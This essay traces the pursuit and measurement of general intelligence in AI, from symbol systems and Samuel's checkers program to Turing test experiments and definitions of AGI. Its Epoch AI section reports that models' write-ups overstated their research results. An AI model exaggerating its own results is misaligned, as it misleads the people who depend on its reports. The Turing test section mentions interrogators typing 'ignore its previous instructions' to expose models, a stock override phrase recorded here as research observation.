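GPS had a general method but no general knowledge, since someone had to describe each new area to it. Newell and Simon nevertheless drew a broad conclusion from twenty years of such programs. In a 1975 lecture, published the next year, they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

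A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger expressions. It has processes that create, change, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression allows the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Ordinary computers come very close to this description. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as a human's. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and the circumstances, within some limits of speed and complexity.

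The hypothesis makes two separate claims:

- *Necessary*: any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.
- *Sufficient*: any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised so as to show general intelligence.

The claim of sufficiency adds less to Turing's argument about universal machines than it might seem to, and neither helps anyone find the program. Newell and Simon addressed that problem with a separate hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. Their evidence was a growing list of tasks that programs could do. Such a list can support a claim about generality but cannot settle it.

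The claim of necessity is bolder because it implies that the human brain is also a symbol system. Newell and Simon supported it with programs that reproduced the steps people take to solve problems, and with the absence of any equally specific rival theory. Neural networks have since provided a rival. A large language model runs on a digital computer, which is a symbol system, but it stores what it has learned in billions of weights, and hardly any single weight represents anything in particular. One can defend the hypothesis by saying that it holds for the hardware, but that gives up the interesting claim about how an intelligent system must be organised.

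Newell and Simon acknowledged that they did not know how a system could find a good way of representing a problem. For example, cutting two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two adjacent squares? One could try every arrangement, but it is much quicker to notice that the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino must cover one of each, so the task is impossible. Newell and Simon would have rated a program that discovered this argument as highly intelligent, but in 1975 they regarded the question of how to find such representations as largely unexplored.

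### Samuel's checkers program

GPS did not improve with practice. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had combined search with learning in a program that played checkers (draughts). Samuel estimated in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached by adding up features such as the advantage in pieces and the freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight.

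The program then worked backwards, assuming its opponent would choose the move that was worst for the program. Suppose move P allows replies scoring +8 and −3, while move Q allows replies scoring +4 and +2. The opponent would answer P with the −3 reply and Q with the +2 reply, so the program would choose Q, even though P offers the highest single score.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program saved positions with the scores it had worked out for them. When a three-move search ended at a position whose saved score came from an earlier three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played good openings and avoided most endgame traps, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

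In the other kind, which he called generalization, the program changed its weights. It compared the score it had given a position earlier with the score it got by looking ahead from a later one, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. One copy of the program, Alpha, did this after each move while playing against another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha failed too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to force it to evaluate positions differently.

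This largely removed the bottleneck Turing had found in teaching by reward, because the program's own search provided the corrections and no person had to mark its moves. After eight or ten hours of machine time, the program could play better than Samuel. Its play also had odd gaps. After 28 games, for example, the generalizing version still could not win with two kings against one in a particular corner of the board. Samuel continued to improve the program, but he acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that it still could not outplay the masters.

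Samuel acknowledged that he had chosen efficiency over generality. He wrote that training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment should eventually lead to a general-purpose learning machine, but that designing a program to learn certain specific things was far more efficient, though it required new programming for each application. He chose a game because its goal and rules were definite and known, and he pointed out that many economically important problems have no such rules. He also supplied the features used in the score, since he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own.

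### Why the field set the general aim aside

The founders expected quick success. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* quotes Simon's forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and Minsky's that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence. By 1975 Newell and Simon themselves could name only a few programs that performed at a professional level. Programs played chess about as well as a competent amateur, and those that had to see, hear or move around fell far short of human ability. Methods that worked on small puzzles failed on large ones because the number of possibilities grew so fast.

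The head of Britain's Science Research Council, Brian Flowers, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for a survey of artificial intelligence to help the council decide on grant applications, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. The council published his survey in 1973 in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report*, with comments from other scientists, including Turing's wartime colleague Donald Michie. Lighthill saw value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the nervous system. He dismissed the work meant to join the two, above all building general-purpose robots, and blamed its failures largely on the "combinatorial explosion". Support in Britain fell sharply. McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific activity, which was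 to study problem solving in its own right, whether or not it had an application or resembled anything in the brain. His criticism of the categories was fair, but it did not show that anyone could control the combinatorial explosion.

Many researchers turned to expert systems, which replaced general methods with hundreds of rules taken from specialists. These systems often worked well within their field but failed easily outside it. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy discussed MYCIN, a program that recommended treatment for bacterial infections. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of the disease long before. MYCIN had no rule about dehydration and didn't account for whether the patient would survive long enough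 for the treatment to help.

The most determined response was to write down the missing knowledge. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc, whose staff entered everyday facts and rules in a logical language, such as that people cannot be in two places at once or that a dead person stays dead. In 1986 Lenat thought the job might take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Turing's estimate for writing an adult mind by hand comes to 3,000 person-years, which he had thought too slow. After four decades, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements but still lacked a child's common sense. The computer scientist Peter Denning later cited Cyc as evidence that some human knowledge cannot be put into words.

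An essay in The New Atlantis uses a coffee mug on a desk to show why the list of facts never ends. The mug will break if it falls from the window but not if it falls on the carpet. It can hold batteries, it would make a poor birthday present, and it took no part in the French Revolution. People can produce such facts when they matter without having memorised them. If a draught blows through the room, the only relevant fact is that the mug can hold down paper. A program with a large store of facts has to find the relevant one, so the problem of search returns, and each added fact gives the program more to consider. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn remarked in a passage that Spector quotes that people do not seem to take longer to reach for the salt because they know more chemistry.

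The essay dates from 2021, when its author thought neural networks had made little progress with common sense. Language models now easily answer questions about mugs, draughts and birthday presents. They learned to do so from text, without anyone having to write out the facts as rules.

### How the general aim returned

Some of the field's senior figures had never been happy with specialization. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson of Stanford University complained that researchers had moved from general problem solvers to programs with narrow expertise, and he predicted a revival of work on general, humanlike competence. He expected the new programs to use specialized ones as tools, much as people do. That prediction has held up well, since language models now use calculators, search engines and other programs. In *From Here to Human-Level AI* (1996), McCarthy argued that human-level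 AI was still achievable but required new basic ideas, especially about common sense. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nilsson recommended building systems with modest initial abilities that people could then educate, which is close to Turing's child machine.

Younger researchers wanted a name for the old aim. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes Ben Goertzel recalling that in the 1990s people considered anyone who talked about building machines that could really think "a nutcase". The American physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, without much effect. Around 2002 Shane Legg, then working with Goertzel, independently suggested it as a book title, and it caught on. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*,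 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the term's appeal as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Joanna Bryson, then working in the field, thought the label insulted other researchers by implying that their work was not serious. She also points out that many supposedly narrow projects, including game playing, later helped machine intelligence to advance.

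The history of the laboratories supports Bryson on this point. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis described its goal as "solving intelligence, and then using that to solve everything else", but its early successes were in video games and the board game Go. OpenAI was founded in 2015 with AGI as its stated purpose. It also worked largely on games and simulated robots at first, and later found that training models to predict text gave them a much broader range of abilities.

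### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered an explanation of this history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes those programs. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. These are also the two routes Turing had proposed.

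Chess was one of Sutton's main examples, and it counts against Newell and Simon's view that brute-force search was an unpromising way to play the game. They had good reasons for this view, since speed does little against exponential growth, but pruning and special hardware made such search more practical. Newell and Simon already knew the pruning method. In the checkers example, a program that has found move Q to be worth +2 can abandon move P as soon as it finds the reply worth −3, without examining any others. In the best case, this reduces a search of ten steps with 30 moves each from 5.9 × 10¹⁴ final positions to about 49 million. Special hardware allowed Deep Blue to examine up to 200 million positions a second. In Go, which has many more possible moves, search also needed networks that had learned by playing against themselves.

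The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems still depended on human ingenuity, which had moved into the design of the networks. For example, people build into image-recognition networks the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also thought it unwise to rely on ever more computing power and data, given their cost.

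Language models have improved enormously since 2019 through larger networks and more training, which supports Sutton's argument about performance. His examples are less useful for judging generality, because chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision are each a single task with a clear measure of success. Search and learning both need such a measure, because a machine with more computing power can try more candidates but still needs a way to tell which are good.

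### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has an unusually good test of a solution, because a program can check every step of a formal proof with complete reliability. In the search for a proof, the state is a list of statements still to be proved, the moves are steps of inference, and the goal is an empty list. Turing described this sort of search in 1948, and machines have now applied it to problems that generations of mathematicians failed to solve.

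On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for a single agent. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth, and a computer checked the proof. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

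Language models' new results in mathematics are much better evidence of general intelligence than Deep Blue's victory, which was little evidence because the machine could only play chess. Mathematics has no fixed board and no limit on the length of a proof, and research often depends on finding a new way to represent a problem, a step Newell and Simon could not explain. Language models can also write software, translate and discuss a novel.

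It is harder to say how much of the Navier–Stokes solution came from the machines. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way. In 1948 Turing would probably have expected contributions to be hard to separate like this, since he thought the human community as a whole, more than any individual, searches for new techniques.

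The main objection to the inference is that a program can't check the answers to most real-life problems the way it can check a proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect this gap is that developers train language models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can grade the answers. No program can grade a decision about whom to hire or whether a research question is worth asking.

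In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported a test closer to open-ended work. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent such a method.

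This supports Kapoor and colleagues, although the task did have a test, since Epoch AI could measure the result. The difficulty was that the test took a lot of time and computing power. A checker can reject a faulty step in a proof almost at once, but testing a new training method takes a large experiment, and a model cannot run a million of those. The models had to choose in advance which ideas to test, which is the kind of selectivity that Newell and Simon regarded as the essence of intelligence. The division between verifiable and open-ended tasks may therefore depend partly on the resources a test requires, and better judgement or less demanding experiments could narrow it.

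Failure at this task also does not rule out general intelligence at an ordinary human level, since very few people could invent a new training method either. Most people can decide what to aim at, an ability that neither test measures. The New Atlantis, drawing on a book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, objects to defining intelligence as the efficient pursuit of objectives, because people also question their objectives and give some of them up. Newell and Simon's definition of a problem starts from a test someone has already supplied. OpenAI's agents did not have to decide that the Navier–Stokes problem mattered, because mathematicians had decided that long before.

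Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. A proof checker would have rejected an exaggerated claim automatically, but in most research a reader has to notice it.

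## What passing the Turing test shows

Turing proposed that a person should question a machine and judge from its answers whether it is intelligent. No program can check for intelligence the way a program can check a formal proof.

### The rules of the game

Turing described an early version of the test, using chess, at the end of his 1948 report. It needs three men. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a "paper machine" by following written rules for choosing moves. C sits in another room, plays against either A or the paper machine, and tries to tell which it is. Turing thought C might find this quite difficult, and said he had done a rougher form of the experiment himself.

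The 1950 version replaces chess with conversation, which can cover almost any subject. Turing began with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, reads their typed answers, and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, but if she insists that she is the woman, the man can type the same thing. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part.

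Later in Turing's paper, a man plays against the machine and no woman is involved. Some commentators have concluded from the paper's first description of the game that the machine must pass for a woman. Copeland, in his introduction to the paper, thinks this unlikely, because in a 1952 broadcast Turing had the machine pretend to be a man. Copeland argues that the original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, sets the score the machine has to match. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of those games, a machine does as well by fooling the interrogator in 30% of its own.

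The interrogator may ask about anything but cannot demand a practical demonstration. In Turing's examples, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and finds a checkmate after 15 seconds. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621 instead of 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but a machine might be programmed to make such a mistake to seem human.

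Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The machine's implied success rate of at least 30% was a forecast of progress, not a pass mark. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing thought it would take at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

### A definition, a sufficient condition or a new question

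Copeland finds no evidence in the text that Turing meant the test as a definition of intelligence, though many writers have called it one. Turing called the game a "criterion" for thinking, and said in 1952 that he did not want to give a definition. He also accepted that a thinking machine might lose, which would be impossible if thinking meant winning the game. Copeland takes success in the game to be sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. In the same way, breathing unaided is enough to show that someone is alive, but a patient on a ventilator is alive too.

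Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion". This fits badly with reading his test as a sufficient condition for thinking, because a meaningless question can't be answered yes. Perhaps he mainly wanted to replace the question. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician who heard him read passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, thought he wrote the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda, to make people take intelligent machines seriously. Yet Turing also replied to nine objections to thinking machines, because he expected some readers to reject his substitute question. The two readings are compatible if Turing meant the game as evidence. An experiment could settle how well a machine plays, and if it played well enough, nobody would have much reason to deny that it thinks.

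The strength of the evidence depends on the questions. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks the machine whether its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to "a summer's day", would work as well with "a spring day". The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A machine that could answer this well on any subject would need a wide range of abilities.

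### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that language models had passed the test with ordinary people as interrogators. A preprint appeared in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the full study in May 2026. The first two experiments involved 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness.

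Interrogators had five minutes to exchange messages of up to 300 characters with both a person and a machine, shown side by side on a split screen. The median conversation had eight messages, or about four in each direction. A third experiment gave 205 Prolific participants fifteen minutes, which raised the median to 22 messages. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5.

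Jones and Bergen told some models to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. The other models received only the rules, some recent news and the goal of convincing the interrogator that they were human. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question.

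The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
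| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators are no better than chance at picking out the person. Across the two five-minute experiments, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games and LLaMa 56%. A machine would also pass if interrogators guessed at random, but they chose correctly in 77% of the five-minute games against ELIZA, so most were not guessing.

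GPT-4.5 met the 30% standard implied by Turing's forecast even without the persona, winning 36% of its games overall. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, came close to 30% among the Prolific participants. Since such an old program can nearly meet this standard, meeting it is weak evidence of intelligence, and Jones and Bergen were right to use a stricter one.

The researchers argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the pass. Every program needs some instructions, and a language model with none would just admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the weights. This is a reasonable defence of the result, but by writing the persona, the researchers worked out for the models some of what an intelligent impostor would have to work out alone. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less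 able to work out what that would take.

### Why winning more than half the games is odd

If a machine imitated people perfectly, interrogators could only guess, and would pick it as the human half the time. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that it differed systematically from the human witnesses. An interrogator who had learned this could reverse every first impression and be right in 73% of games.

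Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen add that human witnesses differ in how human they seem, and that people might have equalled the model if they too had played an introvert who uses slang. The same machine could do worse once interrogators learn its habits and change their expectations.

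A win rate above 50% therefore does not mean that a machine is more intelligent than a person. Two comparisons suggest that the score is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% without the persona to 73% with it, although the model's weights were the same. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write computer programs and translate between languages and ELIZA cannot.

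The interrogators' questions help to explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them, but they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They usually based their choice of witness on style or the flow of the conversation. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Interrogators who chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something were also often right, so a model has to avoid showing much of its knowledge to pass.

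Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in about half its games. That argument would be strong if the human witnesses had been answering hard questions, but a few messages of small talk give a real person little chance to do anything that is hard for a machine.

### Imitation in six tasks

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) is a larger study that covers 72,191 tests of imitation in conversation and other tasks. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems and showed them to 1,916 human judges. In most tests, a judge saw one answer or conversation and decided whether it came from a person or a machine, without being able to ask questions.

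The three language tasks were to write a caption for an image, give the first word that another word brings to mind, and hold a conversation. In the three vision tasks, people and machines named an image's main colour, listed three things in it, or produced a sequence of points where the eyes would look. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a September 2025 preprint of the study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, gives the results by task. The last column below is the average of the other two, and guessing would give about 50%.

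| Task | Human answers identified | Machine answers identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Judges did only slightly better than chance in every task, although many of the machines were weak by current standards. They took conversations between two copies of Blenderbot, a chatbot Facebook released in 2020, to be human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. The result is stronger evidence of how little a judge can learn from reading a short exchange than of Blenderbot's intelligence.

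The result changed completely when judges could ask their own questions. Zhang and colleagues ran live games in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges were right every time, even when the person tried to imitate a machine, which supports Turing's remark that a man pretending to be a machine "would make a very poor showing". Judges could sometimes identify GPT-3.5 because it refused a question on the ground that it was an AI. In a later version of the game, which used a Llama model with its safeguards switched off, judges did make mistakes, though fewer as conversations grew longer.

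Zhang and colleagues also trained simple programs to act as judges. From the captions alone, one program identified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones. Another recognised about 80% of both human and machine eye movements. The programs had far more practice than the human judges, but their success still shows that the machines' answers differed from people's in regular ways that most judges missed. A machine can therefore fool people without being human-like. The best imitators also did not tend to be the systems that scored highest on standard measures of accuracy.

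### Block's lookup table

All these results concern how well machines do in practice. The American philosopher Ned Block raised a deeper objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), arguing that even a perfect performance would not prove intelligence. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar point in 1956. Block imagined a machine that contains every sensible conversation of, say, an hour. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. The argument runs as follows:

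1. If passing a test of a fixed length is enough to make something intelligent, then anything that could pass it would be intelligent.
2. The number of possible typed conversations of that length is finite, so a table could in principle hold a sensible reply to everything the interrogator might type at every stage.
3. A machine that only looked up replies in this table would pass.
4. Such a machine would not be intelligent, because its programmers would have done all the thinking in advance.
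5. Passing is therefore not enough. Whether behaviour is intelligent also depends on how the machine produces it.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. By Shannon's estimate, English text carries roughly one binary digit of information per letter, so each extra letter about doubles the number of sensible messages. For an opening message of 300 characters, the limit in Jones and Bergen's experiments, the table would need

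2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries

Block's machine would need a table with more entries than the observable universe has atoms, about 10⁸⁰, when the conversation had barely begun. Copeland argues that the machine refutes a definition of thinking, which would have to hold in every possible world, including one with room for the table. Turing needed to claim only that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks. In the 1952 broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that a simple program could work out perfect chess given thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that "all the real technical difficulty" lay in the time required.

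Block had already answered in his 1981 paper that his point was conceptual, so the machine needed to be possible only in principle, even if no one could build it. There are too few atoms to build the machine, but that does not make it intelligent. If one accepts premise 4, intelligence requires more than giving the right answers.

Block and Copeland are both right, because they are discussing different claims. Block's argument refutes the view that intelligent behaviour is all there is to intelligence. It weakens the test as evidence of intelligence much less, since any real machine that passes a long and varied test must produce its replies from something far smaller than a table of conversations. The 405 billion weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, which is too few to store a reply for every possible conversation. The model has to construct replies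 to new messages using patterns that apply to many cases.

This defence of the test is weaker for short conversations. People open a chat in a fairly small number of ways, and stock replies can cover much of a four-message exchange of small talk. ELIZA won nearly a quarter of its five-minute games with a few rules and no table of conversations. A machine can rely less on prepared answers when the questions are more varied and unexpected.

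### What a pass is evidence of

Jones and Bergen's results are good evidence that a suitably instructed language model can take a stranger's place in a short conversation without the other person noticing. This is a human-level ability, and it matters for fraud and for jobs that consist largely of brief exchanges. Participants who often used chatbots or knew more about language models were no better at spotting the machine.

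The results are much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because most interrogators never asked for anything that required it. They are no evidence that the models can gain lasting knowledge from experience, since the game doesn't require a witness to do so. Even a flawless conversation would leave open whether the machine understands its words, and John Searle used his Chinese room argument to dispute that it would.

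A stricter Turing test could provide some evidence of general intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting hours, with expert interrogators, rewards for correct judgments and a chance to practise. Expertise seems to help, since 33 AI specialists recognised machine-written answers better than other judges in Zhang and colleagues' language tasks. Over several hours, an interrogator could teach both witnesses an invented game, watch them play, and later ask how they would change the rules. A machine that passed many such tests would show that it can learn unfamiliar tasks within a conversation, which is much closer to general intelligence than making small talk is.

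A machine's failure in the Turing test would be hard to interpret. A machine asked to learn a game might fail because it could not learn it, or because it learned too fast to pass as human. An examiner interested only in intelligence would therefore do better to score the machine's performance without requiring it to seem human.

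## What general intelligence means and how it is measured

To score a machine's intelligence without requiring it to seem human, researchers must choose the tasks and the people to compare it with. The usual definition of AGI, which Legg and Goertzel used when they popularised the term, is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine definitions for Google DeepMind and noted that this one leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

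### Which human?

"Anything a human can do" might refer to a typical person, to the best expert at each task, or to everyone working together. An invented example shows how far apart these standards are. Ana is a translator, Ben a lawyer and Carla a programmer, and each takes three tests scored out of 100.

| | Translation | Contract law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Ben | 15 | 85 | 20 |
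| Carla | 20 | 15 | 95 |

The median score on every test is 20, and the best scores are 90, 85 and 95. A machine that scored 50 on all three would easily outscore the typical person. It would beat each of the three specialists outside their own job but lose to them within it. Together, the specialists could also do things that none could do alone, such as produce software for translating contracts, so matching all people combined is the most demanding standard.

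*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing machines with something close to the typical person. Machines and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would take the same tests of ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues think a machine that scored above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample.

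This is harder than it sounds, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. Scores tend to be positively correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be about one in eleven.

Morris and colleagues set a higher standard by comparing a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge its written English against that of literate, fluent English speakers. By the same rule, its legal work would be compared with that of lawyers, and its Finnish with that of Finnish speakers. A machine that matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks could therefore do more than any one person.

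*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) uses several standards for general intelligence instead of one. Johnson, summarising the article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Nobody denies that people who never make such a discovery have general intelligence, so a machine's failure to make one would be weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

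### Definitions by economic value

Companies often define general intelligence by the tasks people will pay for. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues like the focus on what a machine can do and note that economic value offers a possible way to measure it. But some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. A machine may also be able to do a job that the law or public opinion prevents it from doing.

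Some definitions use money directly. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. According to a 2024 TechCrunch report, OpenAI and Microsoft considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) cite this report in *A Definition of AGI* and object that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

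The set of valuable tasks also changes. In a country where most paid work was farming, a fleet of self-driving ploughs and harvesters could meet OpenAI's definition without being able to read. When machines do a job cheaply, its market value tends to fall, so progress in AI changes which work counts as valuable. Economic definitions are useful for contracts and for forecasting employment, but meeting one is neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence.

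*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The criticism is a good reason to keep the terms apart, especially if AGI has its economic meaning, since a ten-year-old has general intelligence but could not do most paid work.

### Legg and Hutter: success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no reference to humans. In their mathematical version, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward in each round, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, earning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always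 to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice and change its guess.

Their measure adds up the agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
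- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could work out and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. Environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. For example, the natural next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5, and an examiner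 would mark that answer wrong.

Suppose there were only two environments. One, with a complexity of 5 digits, is a game that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time. The other, with a complexity of 15 digits, is chess. Real complexities would be much larger, but these give simple weights of 1/32 and 1/32,768.

| Agent | Reward in the alternating game | Reward in chess | Universal intelligence |
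|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 1 | 0/32 + 1/32,768 ≈ 0.00003 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9/32 + 0/32,768 ≈ 0.028 |

The simple learner scores about 920 times as high, although it cannot play chess. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, because such a program can learn simple patterns in many environments. They did not know how a person would score, and suggested that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialized for human senses.

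Nobody can compute this measure exactly. To find K, one must rule out every shorter program, but some of these may run for a very long time without giving an answer, and Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can tell which will never finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although they can check a real sequence for only some regularities. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tried to make the measure usable, but acknowledged that building a practical test from it was "not straightforward".

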